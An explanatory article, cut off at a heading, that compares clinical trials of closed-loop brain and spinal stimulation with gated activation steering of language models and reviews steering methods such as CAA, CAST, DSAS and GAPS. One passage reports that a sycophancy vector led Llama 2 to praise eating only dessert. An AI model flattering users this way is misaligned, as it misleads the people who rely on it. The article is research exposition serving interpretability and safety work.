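# What closed-loop brain stimulation can teach about gated steering of AI models

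## Closed-loop brain stimulation and gated steering of AI models

Closed-loop neurostimulation is a medical treatment in which an implanted device measures activity in the nervous system and adjusts its electrical pulses accordingly. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and chronic pain. It grew out of open-loop stimulation, in which the device delivers pulses at fixed settings regardless of the patient's current state.

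Steering a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, means changing the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, which changes its behaviour without retraining it. Always-on steering applies the change at every step, while gated steering applies it only when those numbers meet a condition, such as resembling the pattern that harmful requests usually produce.

Closed-loop brain stimulation and gated steering both detect a state and then intervene. Medicine has used this approach for longer, since US regulators approved a closed-loop brain implant for epilepsy in 2013. It is unclear how much of the medical evidence is useful to people who steer models. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) likened their gated method to a brain-computer interface for language models, but few publications compare the evidence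 from the two fields. Most conclusions about models drawn from work with patients are therefore inferences, and each needs its own justification.

### Three implants

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin sends current through them. For Parkinson's disease, the usual targets are the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus internus, two structures that help control movement. Conventional DBS is open-loop and runs continuously. It relieves symptoms well, but Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, note that it does not respond when disease-related brain activity fluctuates. Adaptive DBS is the closed-loop version. Its electrodes also record the summed activity of nearby cells, from which the device computes beta power, the strength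 of brain rhythms at about 13 to 30 cycles a second. High beta power accompanies slow, stiff movement and falls as symptoms ease, according to Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. The device raises its pulse amplitude when beta power is high and lowers it when beta power is low. Some versions react to bursts of beta lasting little more than half a second. Others use an upper and a lower threshold and update only every few minutes, to follow the rise and fall of the patient's medication levels.

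Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) treats epilepsy that drugs do not control. The device sits in the skull, with up to two leads placed inside the brain or on its surface, close to where the seizures begin. It continuously analyses the recorded brain signal and computes simple features, such as "line length", which grows as the signal becomes faster and taller. When a feature passes a threshold that a clinician has set for that patient, the device delivers a short burst of pulses. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, explain that a burst near the place of onset may cut a seizure short or make the next one less likely. The output is either on or off, which engineers call bang-bang control.

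Spinal cord stimulation (SCS) treats chronic pain. The electrodes lie just outside the membrane that surrounds the spinal cord, and each pulse activates nerve fibres along the back of the cord. When the patient bends or coughs, the distance between electrode and cord changes, so a fixed current activates few fibres at one moment and many at the next. A closed-loop stimulator records the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), which is the combined electrical response of the fibres that a pulse activates. It then adjusts the strength of the next pulse to keep this response near a target. The ECAP does not measure pain, and Marks and colleagues state explicitly that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain relief.

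### Steering a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are a type of network called a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that makes steering easy to follow. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and it does no computing of its own. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's,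 which is how early words influence later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, including the residual stream, and they differ with every input. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Steering changes the activations but not the weights.

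To steer, one needs a direction to push in, and the common way to find it is to compare two sets of examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers. Each question went into the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers recorded the residual stream at that letter, at one chosen layer, and averaged the differences:

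v = average over all pairs of (activations with the behaviour − activations without it)

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so whatever else the question evokes in the model largely cancels out. The result v is a steering vector. During use, the researchers add it to the residual stream h at the same layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The layers above then process the altered vector as they would any other. In one example, the researchers presented Meta's model Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was added at α = 2, and recommended a balanced diet at α = −2.

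The effect can be large, but it varies considerably between behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, adding a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, at α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding a sycophancy vector at the same α slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of α because larger values made the text worse.

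They added the vector at every token after the prompt, so this was always-on steering. Its drawback is plain in the case of refusals. Lee and colleagues point out that a vector which makes a model refuse harmful requests makes it refuse harmless ones too. A gate is meant to prevent this:

h becomes h + α g(h) v

Here g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activations, h. The model runs unchanged when g(h) is 0 and is steered at full strength when it is 1, so a gate fixed at 1 is always-on steering. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe two existing methods. In the method of Lee and colleagues, g(h) is either 0 or 1, depending on how closely h aligns with a stored direction. DSAS sets g(h) using a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a state from activations, so it can vary the steering strength.

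### The parts of the loop

The table compares the two kinds of loop. The clinical entries follow Marks and colleagues. The machine entries are inferred by matching parts by function, which does not yet show whether the parts work equally well.

| Part of the loop | In an implant | In a steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Electrodes that record from the brain or spinal cord | Software that copies the activations at a chosen layer and token |
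| Signal | Beta power (DBS), features of the brain recording (RNS), ECAP amplitude (SCS) | Similarity to a stored direction, or the output of a probe |
| Threshold or target | A beta target, a seizure-detection threshold, an ECAP target | A cut-off value for the signal; a graded gate may have none |
| Controller | On/off switching, two thresholds, or continuous correction | The gate g(h) |
| Dose | Amplitude, waveform, timing and place of the pulses | Strength α g(h), direction v, and the tokens and layers that receive it |
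| Response | Changed nerve activity, then changed symptoms | Changed activations in later layers, then changed text |

The dose needs the most care. Marks and colleagues count as dose only what affects how energy enters the body, and they add that two devices delivering an identical dose to the target tissue are indistinguishable to the body. In model steering, readers often notice only α, but it is just one part of the dose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at only the fortieth layer but at every token position, while *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes steering at all layers but only at the final token. The same α would mean quite different interventions in these two set-ups, much as two milliamps would at two different electrodes.

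Marks and colleagues sort control signals by whether designers expect stimulation to change them. A reactive biomarker does respond to stimulation, so each new measurement carries news about the last dose. There are three types:

- Type 1 stands in for the clinical outcome and persists after stimulation stops. Marks and colleagues place the RNS detection features here, though they concede some overlap with type 2.
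- Type 2 is a short-lived change which shows that the treatment is engaging its mechanism. Beta power and the ECAP belong here.
- Type 3 shows only that energy has reached the tissue, as with the electric field during a pulse.

A predictive biomarker is informative but does not respond to stimulation. Posture is the standard example. A device may change its current when the patient lies down, but the new current does not change the patient's posture. Whether a measurement is predictive or reactive depends on how the device uses it, so the classification can differ between devices.

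Gates can also be divided into predictive and reactive ones. Lee and colleagues check their condition once, while the model processes the prompt and before any steering. Steering cannot alter the prompt, so the signal is predictive in the sense of Marks and colleagues. If the condition holds, they add the vector at every later token, however the answer develops. Fereidouni and colleagues evaluate their gates at every generation step. By then the text contains words that the model wrote under steering, so the signal is reactive.

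The path from the intervention back to the sensor can be much narrower in a transformer than in a brain. If the gate and the steering vector sit at the same layer, steering can influence the gate only through the words the model has already written, because the vector affects only the layers above, while the gate's activations for the next token depend on the layers below. If the gate sits above the vector, steering can also influence it directly.

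Loops also differ in what they regulate. Marks and colleagues distinguish major loops, which track a signal tied to the disease, from minor loops, which keep some component of the system steady. Their example of a major loop is adaptive DBS guided by beta power. Closed-loop SCS is a minor loop because it holds the activation of nerve fibres roughly constant as the patient moves, without using pain as an input. A steadier dose can still help patients, but good results from closed-loop SCS support steady delivery and don't show that a device can detect pain and treat it on demand.

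A gate that responds to signs of toxic text is the AI counterpart of a major loop. Steering can also use minor loops. Nguyen and Vu (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard engineering method that also drives some closed-loop SCS. It computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. In their method, the correction continues from layer to layer and aligns the activations with a target direction. This regulates how the steering is delivered but doesn't determine whether the current text needs steering, so evidence about one kind of loop should not count as evidence about the other.

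### When a clinical finding carries over

A clinical finding about brain stimulation carries over to steering if its cause is also present in an AI model. This is a stricter test than whether diagrams of the two systems look alike, which is weak grounds for applying a result from one field to the other. The causes of clinical findings fall into three kinds: acting on an imperfect detector, feedback between the intervention and the signal, and biology or hardware.

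Any system that acts on an imperfect detector will sometimes act when it should not and sometimes fail to act when it should. Lee and colleagues warn that in gated steering, a threshold set too low leads to frequent unnecessary interventions, and one set too high may miss the cases that matter. Clinicians face the same trade-off when they set thresholds for brain implants, so their experience is relevant.

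Feedback arises when the intervention changes the signal that controls it. For example, stimulation lowers beta power, which reduces stimulation, and beta power may then rise again. A badly tuned spinal cord stimulation (SCS) loop can overshoot its target and oscillate around it. These findings should apply to gates that measure at every token, because steering changes the text and the text changes the next measurement, but not to a gate that checks the prompt only once, which has no feedback.

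Biology and hardware account for much of the rest. As tissue heals after surgery, its contact with the electrode keeps changing, which alters how many fibres a given current activates. Batteries also run down. A language model has no healing tissue or implanted battery, so clinical findings with these causes don't apply to it.

Many findings carry over to AI models only in part, so it matters how one states them. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that electrical signals from the heart can contaminate the beta recording and wrongly trigger or suppress adaptive stimulation. A model has no counterpart to the heartbeat, but the general problem carries over. The device responds to a number that something other than the disease can raise, and a gate likewise opens for any text that happens to produce the right activations.

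Passing the test gives a reason to expect the same kind of problem in a model, but it doesn't show how large the problem will be. For example, the false-trigger rate in a model can't be estimated from the rate in patients. Failing the test doesn't rule out a similar problem, because a network might develop one from other causes, but evidence for that would have to come from networks.

Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, which is one of the differences from brains that affect nearly every application of the test. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists advantages over work on brains: researchers can record every neuron, the recordings have no noise, and the same neurons can be recorded again later, unchanged. A brain implant has only a few contacts and picks up a faint signal. But a detector that reads activations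 exactly can still be wrong, because the claim that a particular pattern means "harmful request" is a guess from examples.

Another difference is that a brain can reorganise itself under stimulation, while a model's weights are normally frozen during use. Marks and colleagues note that in epilepsy and depression the benefit of stimulation may take weeks or months to appear. Steering does not change a model with frozen weights in this way. Steered text affects the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same weights as before. Steering would have a lasting effect if developers later trained the model on its own steered output.

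Researchers can also run an AI model on the same prompt with and without the intervention. Clinical researchers can't repeat a patient's day, so they must compare different days or different people. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always chose the most probable next token, so that any difference between two answers to a prompt came from the steering strength α alone. The researchers still included a run at α = 0, because a different software system had produced the original answers. They wanted to check whether their copy of the model drifted from those answers before attributing any change to steering.

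## Clinical trials comparing closed-loop with open-loop stimulation

A patient may improve after switching from open-loop to closed-loop stimulation for at least three reasons. The pulses may arrive at better moments. The device may deliver less current in total, which can help by itself because too much stimulation causes side effects. Or the patient may benefit from extra attention from clinicians, who have to choose new settings and check them over several visits, and whose old settings may have been mediocre.

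A developer who replaces always-on steering with a gate faces the same ambiguity. A gate usually steers fewer tokens, which lowers the total dose, and the developer may also choose a new strength α when fitting it. This parallel is an inference, but it depends only on how one compares two interventions, not on biology. The designs of the clinical trials therefore matter here as much as their results.

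Most direct comparisons concern Parkinson's disease. The main epilepsy trial of RNS compared it with sham stimulation, so the trial cannot show whether closed-loop stimulation works better than open-loop stimulation.

### Adaptive against random timing

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation in advanced Parkinson disease* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2013) is one of the oldest trials and the cleanest test of timing. It studied eight patients in the days between two operations, one to implant the electrodes and one to implant the pulse generator. In the meantime, the wires ran out through the scalp to an external stimulator and a portable computer. The patients had taken no Parkinson's medication since the night before. The computer filtered each recording around the patient's own beta peak and averaged the beta strength over 400 milliseconds. When the average crossed a threshold, the current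 came on within about 40 milliseconds and stayed on until beta fell again. The researchers set each threshold by trial and error, aiming for stimulation about half the time without losing the clinical effect.

Each patient went through four conditions in random order: adaptive stimulation, continuous stimulation, bursts at random times, and no stimulation. The voltage was the same in all three kinds of stimulation. The random bursts were on 43% of the time and the adaptive bursts 44%, with average gaps between bursts of 0.85 and 0.84 seconds. The random and adaptive conditions therefore differed mainly in whether the bursts coincided with high beta.

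Three specialists scored videos of the patients' arm movements without knowing which condition they were watching. Compared with no stimulation, symptoms improved by 50% with adaptive stimulation, 31% with continuous stimulation and 7% with random bursts. The 7% improvement was not statistically significant. Examiners who knew the condition reported larger improvements, at 66%, 54% and 34% respectively, but the ranking was the same.

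The comparison with random bursts shows that timing mattered, since the dose was nearly equal. The comparison with continuous stimulation is harder to interpret, because adaptive stimulation delivered less than half the energy (132 microwatts against 270). But the lower dose can't fully explain the difference, because random bursts lowered the dose about as much and did far worse than continuous stimulation. Retuning probably doesn't explain it either, since the electrode contact and the voltage stayed the same.

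It is unclear how far this result extends, because each patient experienced each condition only once, for roughly ten minutes, on one side of the brain. The adaptive blocks also lasted longer than the continuous ones, averaging 640 seconds against 507. Little and colleagues estimate from earlier work that only about half the effect of switching stimulation on or off appears within five minutes, so if examiners saw patients later in the longer blocks, the comparison favored adaptive stimulation. The continuous stimulation was also only roughly tuned. The researchers raised the voltage in half-volt steps every few minutes until they saw a benefit without side effects, whereas a clinic may refine the settings over months. Adaptive stimulation might have had a smaller advantage over well-tuned continuous DBS.

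### A better-tuned opponent

A later trial at the University of California, San Francisco, addressed this last problem. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) reported on the trial's first three patients. A specialist had optimised their continuous stimulation for between 11 and 31 months before the comparison began, and the patients had fine-tuned it at home. Each patient then named the movement symptom that still bothered them most. The researchers also tracked the opposite symptom to see whether the device merely traded slowness for involuntary movement.

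They searched recordings from the subthalamic nucleus and the surface of the brain, made during stimulation, for the signal that best predicted each patient's symptoms, rather than assuming it was beta. The best predictor was a gamma rhythm at 65 to 70 cycles a second, which is strong when medication is working and the patient tends to move too much. The device therefore lowered its current when gamma was high and raised it when gamma was low. These changes followed the rise and fall of medication over minutes to hours, a much slower loop than the one Little and colleagues used.

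The three patients lived at home and alternated between adaptive and open-loop stimulation in blocks of several days, in random order and without knowing which mode was on. Each mode ran for about a month in total. All three spent less time with their most bothersome symptom in adaptive mode, and the difference was statistically significant in each patient (p < 0.001). The opposite symptom did not change in two patients and improved in the third. In the two patients whose relevant symptoms could be measured with wrist-worn sensors, the sensors also recorded less fluctuation in movement in adaptive mode. Quality of life improved in two patients; the third had already rated it near the top of the scale.

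*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), the final paper from this trial, adds a fourth patient and reaches the same conclusion. According to the *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptom fell by about half.

Adaptive stimulation delivered more energy on average than continuous stimulation, about 15% more during waking hours, although this varied a good deal between patients, and about 35% more at night. A lower dose therefore does not explain this benefit. The patients might have done as well on a constant higher current, but the trial had no arm to test this, and no arm with randomly timed changes. This possibility is less likely because clinicians had many months of optimisation in which to try a higher setting. A simple increase would also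 probably have worsened the opposite symptom, as too much stimulation tends to cause involuntary movement or slurred speech. Better timing is the most plausible explanation, but the trial's design does not isolate it as the 2013 experiment did.

All four patients were men whose symptoms still fluctuated under good continuous treatment, so a device that follows fluctuations had room to improve on it. The trial can show that such patients exist, but four people are too few to estimate how common they are.

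Timing can also matter on a much shorter scale. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that raises the current on one side of the brain while the opposite leg swings forward. It made walking steadier and more symmetrical in five patients, and in a double-blind crossover comparison with continuous DBS, it reduced falls without worsening movement overall.

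### ADAPT-PD

Medtronic, which made the device, ran a much larger trial called ADAPT-PD. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adaptive DBS in February 2025 based on that trial. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results for 68 participants. The FDA's review, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), gives more detail about what happened to the people who dropped out.

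All participants already had implants and were stable on continuous stimulation. They first spent about a month on their existing settings. Clinicians then had up to two months to set up and adjust two adaptive modes. The single-threshold mode reacts within seconds, while the dual-threshold mode reacts over minutes and holds the current steady when the signal is between its two thresholds. Participants who accepted both modes used each for a month, in random order.

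The main measure was a diary in which participants noted every half hour, for at least three days, whether they were asleep, whether their symptoms were under control, and whether they had troublesome involuntary movements. "Good time" below means time with symptoms under control and no troublesome involuntary movements.

Many participants never reached the comparison. Fifteen of the 68 left before the end of the first month, ten of them because their brain recordings failed the signal check. Of the 52 who went on to set-up, clinicians got the dual-threshold mode running in 46 and the single-threshold mode in 43. Six participants then found the dual-threshold mode unacceptable, and eight found the single-threshold mode unacceptable, because it worked worse than continuous stimulation or had side effects that interfered with their lives. That left 40 participants in the dual-threshold analysis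 and 35 in the single-threshold analysis, and only 30 people used both modes.

The primary endpoint allowed some loss of good time. Under the original plan, a patient counted as a success if good time fell by no more than one standard deviation from its level under continuous stimulation, and the goal was success in at least half the patients. Because a standard deviation measures how widely results vary, a larger loss could count as a success when participants differed more. The FDA found that this dependence on the trial's own data raised the risk of a false positive when the results were skewed, as they were in single-threshold mode.

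The revised criterion allowed a loss of up to two hours of good time a day. It is stricter than the original, but it was set after the fact, so the FDA treats the results as descriptive and draws no formal statistical conclusion from them. The 91% success rate in dual-threshold mode means that 91% of the analysed patients lost no more than two hours of good time a day compared with before.

| Outcome | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
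|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 40 | 35 |
| Met the revised endpoint | 91% | 79% |
| Met it, when the analysis includes patients who rejected the mode | 79% | 64% |
| Average change in good time per day | +1.3 hours | +0.6 hours |
| Average change in time with poorly controlled symptoms | −1.6 hours | −0.7 hours |
| Patients with more good time / less good time | 22 / 13 | 13 / 16 |

The figures for individual patients in the last row come from Koeglsperger and colleagues, and the other figures come from the FDA. The third row matters most for anyone deciding whether to offer the treatment. When the analysis includes people who tried a mode and rejected it, the lower confidence limit for single-threshold mode drops to 46%, below the trial's goal of 50%. This analysis still excludes everyone without a usable signal.

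The average gain of 1.3 hours in dual-threshold mode is just above the one hour a day that the FDA calls clinically significant, but results varied widely between patients. More than a third of the patients with a recorded change had less good time than before, and in single-threshold mode more patients lost good time than gained it. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a diary covering a few days may fall in an unusually good or bad week. Nobody can yet predict which patients will gain.

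Patients' preferences don't settle the matter either. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation although they had less good time on it. These patients may have felt a benefit that the diary missed, such as steadier days, or they may have expected the newer treatment to be better. We can't tell which from this trial, because participants always knew whether they were on continuous or adaptive stimulation. Only the choice between the two adaptive modes was random and hidden from them, and the trial paper reports no significant difference in success rates between those modes.

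The order of treatments is a further weakness. Continuous stimulation always came first, with the settings participants already had and without the period of careful adjustment that preceded adaptive stimulation. The FDA's review lists three visits to reprogram devices because of stimulation-related complaints in the first phase and 77 in the adjustment phase. (These counts include 17 additional patients with a newer type of stimulation.) Many of the 77 visits dealt with problems that the new modes had caused, but they still gave clinicians repeated chances to improve the settings.

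Koeglsperger and colleagues say that data on reprogramming continuous DBS are limited, but that clinical experience suggests gains similar in size to those in ADAPT-PD. So a careful clinician might have gained about the same hour or so by retuning continuous DBS, without closing the loop. By comparison, starting DBS in a patient who has never had it often adds three to five good hours a day.

A smaller study raises the same concern. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients for two weeks on each kind of stimulation, without blinding. Their well-being improved on adaptive stimulation, but the improvement in movement fell just short of statistical significance. Fleeting and colleagues report that the adaptive settings took an average of seven sessions to adjust, and that the current then varied over a range of only 0.6 milliamps. Such small variations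 may well be enough to help, but after so much adjustment it is hard to credit the loop with all of the benefit.

The energy saving in ADAPT-PD was modest, with the device delivering 15% less energy in single-threshold mode than under continuous stimulation. The trial paper gives a P value of .01, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and reports no difference from dual-threshold mode. Later accounts give figures between 11% and 15% and differ on the saving in dual-threshold mode, but the result is still far from the halving reported in 2013. The battery may save less, because these figures cover only energy delivered to the brain, and Koeglsperger and colleagues note that sensing can raise a device's power use by up to about 15%. The mode with the better diary results did not save more energy, which gives little support to the idea that a lower dose explains those results.

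Most ADAPT-PD participants stayed on adaptive stimulation during the follow-up of about ten months, though their quality-of-life scores did not change. Anyone who went back to continuous stimulation left the study, so the later figures describe people who were content with adaptive stimulation. The trial is good evidence that patients with a usable signal can tolerate adaptive DBS for a long time, but much weaker evidence that it is better than continuous DBS whose settings were adjusted just as recently.

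### A blinded trial and a pooled estimate

*Adaptive vs Conventional Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a trial of another implant, the AlphaDBS made by the Italian company Newronika, in which patients did not know which mode was on. The results cover 15 patients, 11 of whom received the device when the battery of an older implant ran out. After a day on each mode in hospital, they spent two weeks on each at home. Good time averaged 12.0 hours a day with adaptive stimulation and 11.2 hours with continuous stimulation. It varied by several hours between patients in both modes, and the conference abstract gives no statistical test of the difference. Scores on the standard movement examination were nearly the same in both modes.

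At the end of the trial, 90% of the patients chose adaptive stimulation without knowing which mode it was. This is better evidence of a felt benefit than the preferences in ADAPT-PD, because expectation had less influence on the choice. Isaias and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may miss something that patients notice. They may be right, but the patients knew they were comparing two modes, and the trial had only 15 people, so the 90% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. According to the abstract, involuntary movements were also milder with adaptive stimulation, but the scores it gives (7.3 for adaptive, 4.9 for continuous, on a scale where higher is worse) would mean the opposite. The figures may be in the wrong order, so it seems best to set that result aside.

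Pooling the trials has not shown a clear advantage for adaptive stimulation. *Effectiveness of Adaptive/Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation Compared to Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2026 conference abstract by Dagostini, Rech and Fruett, combined scores on the movement examination and found a standardised mean difference of −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.23). This measure divides the difference between treatments by the spread of the scores, which makes trials comparable, and a negative value favours adaptive stimulation. The estimate is close to zero, and the interval includes both a moderate benefit and a small harm.

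Even this estimate is uncertain. The abstract reports that four trials with 63 patients qualified, but then describes five small studies that favoured adaptive stimulation, plus ADAPT-PD, which favoured continuous stimulation. These can't be the same set of trials. The review was also meant to cover randomised comparisons of adaptive with continuous DBS, but ADAPT-PD randomised only the order of the two adaptive modes. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe the movement scores in ADAPT-PD as modestly favouring the dual-threshold mode. The choice of mode may explain the disagreement, but the abstract does not specify which mode the review used.

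Koeglsperger and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement by about 34% relative to continuous stimulation and used about 55% less energy. Those studies were mostly brief, and many took place soon after surgery. The average advantage shrank as trials became longer and moved into patients' homes. A gate tested on a short list of prompts against a hastily chosen α might also show a smaller advantage in more thorough tests. This too is an inference, based on the likely cause being a weak comparison, which can occur in any field.

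A movement examination in a clinic may also be a poor way to measure the benefit of adaptive stimulation. It records how the patient moves at one moment, often in a fixed medication state, while adaptive stimulation is meant to help with changes over the day. A real benefit could therefore hardly affect the score. Oehrn and colleagues measured how many hours each patient spent with a symptom the patient had chosen, and found a much clearer effect.

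### Steady delivery in the spinal cord

The strongest blinded result comes from the EVOKE trial, which randomly assigned 134 people with chronic back and leg pain to closed-loop or open-loop SCS, using the same implant in both groups. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who had which mode. Mekhail, Levy and colleagues published the first results in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2020. After three months, 82% of the closed-loop group and 60% of the open-loop group had at least half their pain relieved without taking more pain medication. After a year, the figures were 83% and 61%.

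The follow-up papers reported that the gap between the groups lasted through three years. After two years, 79% of the closed-loop group and 54% of the open-loop group had their pain reduced by at least half. After three years, the figures were 78% and 49%.

EVOKE avoids the main problem of ADAPT-PD. Everyone received a new device and a new round of programming, so retuning can't easily explain the difference between the groups. But the trial did not match the groups for total nerve activation, so it can't fully separate the effect of steadier stimulation from the effect of more or less stimulation.

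Saluda Medical, which makes the device, paid for the trial, and the main outcome was the patients' own rating of their pain. The trial was blinded to reduce bias in these ratings, but patients on a fixed current might have guessed their group from sudden surges of sensation when they coughed or moved. The trial had no group without stimulation, so the success rates in both groups include any placebo effect, and the difference between them is more reliable than either rate.

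Closed-loop SCS is a minor loop, so EVOKE supports methods that keep a steering effect constant across inputs. It does not show whether a model should be steered only in certain states.

### The same pulse in two brain states

In *Direct Brain Stimulation Modulates Encoding States and Memory Performance in Humans*, Ezzyat, Kahana and colleagues (2017) studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the brain to locate the source of their seizures. The patients studied lists of words and later tried to recall them. Using recordings made without stimulation, the researchers trained a classifier to predict when a patient was likely to remember a word and when they were likely to forget it. They then stimulated the brain during some of the words, regardless of its state. Stimulation tended to help memory when the brain was in a poor state for learning and to harm it when the state was good.

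This finding goes beyond the trials in Parkinson's disease, where badly timed stimulation was mostly wasted. Here the same pulse could help or harm, depending on what the brain was already doing, and an average over all moments would have hidden both effects. This is the closest clinical parallel to the argument for gating a steering vector. The vector is added to a network's existing activations, and later layers process the sum, so there is reason to expect its effect to depend on those activations. Only tests on models can show whether a given vector does harm in the wrong state.

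The researchers next let the classifier control the stimulation. In 2018 Ezzyat and colleagues reported on 25 patients whose lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, was stimulated only when the classifier predicted a lapse. Recall improved by about 15%. Kahana and Rizzuto, in *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, later described a total of 47 patients in sham-controlled, double-blind sessions. They found reliable benefits when the electrodes were near the white matter tracts that connect that region with other parts of the brain. Their abstract gives no effect size. Both work for Nia Therapeutics, which is developing an implant for this purpose.

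A sham comparison can show that triggered stimulation is better than none, but not that it is better than the same amount of stimulation at other times. So the argument for triggering stimulation still depends on the 2017 result, in which the researchers sorted the moments by brain state afterwards. The argument would be stronger if a trial gave one group of patients triggered pulses and another group the same number at random times, as Little and colleagues did for movement.

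## How gated steering works and how it compares with always-on steering

The memory experiments gave a reason to stimulate only when the brain is in the right state. Several research groups have built gates meant to steer language models only when the model is in the right state. Their methods differ in what they measure in the activations and in how they use that measurement to set the steering strength.

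### Switches and dimmers

The method of Lee and colleagues, known as CAST (conditional activation steering), works like a switch. Besides the steering vector v, it needs a condition vector c, also extracted from contrasting examples, which points towards the state to detect, such as a harmful request. While the model processes the prompt, CAST measures how closely the activations h align with c:

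cos(h, c) = ⟨h, c⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

Here ⟨h, c⟩ is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine exceeds a threshold τ, the gate opens and stays open for the whole answer. With τ at 0.30, a prompt that scores 0.29 gets no steering and one that scores 0.31 gets steering at full strength, much like the on/off control in an epilepsy implant.

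Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with something closer to a dimmer. Their method, DSAS, blends the original activations with the steered ones:

h becomes (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

T(h) is what h would become if an existing steering method were applied at full strength. If that method adds αv, the formula reduces to h + α g(h) v, which matches the general formula for gated steering. A gate value of 0.25 moves the activations a quarter of the way from h to T(h).

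The gate is a probe with an output between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers collect texts that show the unwanted behaviour and neutral texts that should not trigger steering. They average each text's activations over all tokens at a given layer, then fit a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to separate the two groups. They use averages because nobody has labelled which words make a toxic sentence toxic. During generation, the probe receives activations from one token at a time instead of the averages it was trained on, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that its confidence is still well calibrated.

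A gate that scales steering by a probe's output may never close completely. If a layer carries little information about the behaviour, its probe gives values near 0.5 for everything, and every token is steered at about half strength. The researchers suggest skipping such layers when a developer wants to be cautious. When they trained the gate and the steering together without a penalty for changing neutral texts, the gate learned values close to 1 for all inputs, which is always-on steering. A gate trained this way becomes selective only if the training includes examples of text it should leave unchanged.

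DSAS steers at several layers, which creates a feedback loop within a single pass through the model, similar to the loop in adaptive DBS. The probe at a higher layer reads activations that steering at lower layers has already changed. If those activations now look less toxic, the probe's output falls and DSAS steers less at that layer.

### Choosing which neurons to change

CAST and DSAS scale the whole steering vector up or down. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that this still changes more than necessary. The vector has one entry for each neuron, by which they mean one of the numbers in the residual stream, and Google's small open model Gemma-3 4B has 2,560 of them. Some neurons carry no information about toxicity. Others do, but already have a value typical of harmless text. GAPS therefore adds two tests to an existing gate. For neuron number d, the update is:

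h_d becomes h_d + α g(h) s_d p_d(h_d) v_d

s_d and p_d are each 0 or 1, so a neuron changes only if it passes both tests and the main gate is open.

The separability test, s_d, is fixed in advance. It estimates how often a neuron has a higher value on a random toxic example than on a random non-toxic one. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5. A neuron passes if its score differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. With 700 examples of each kind, passing requires a score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

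The likelihood test, p_d, runs at every token. The researchers fit one bell curve to the neuron's values on toxic examples and another to its values on non-toxic ones. They steer the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread in both, they steer it only when its value is above 1, so they leave a value of 0.4 unchanged even in the middle of a toxic sentence.

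The likelihood test contributes more than the separability test. Fereidouni and colleagues tried each alone in eight combinations of model, main gate and task, and the likelihood test suppressed the unwanted content better in seven.

### Correcting only the shortfall

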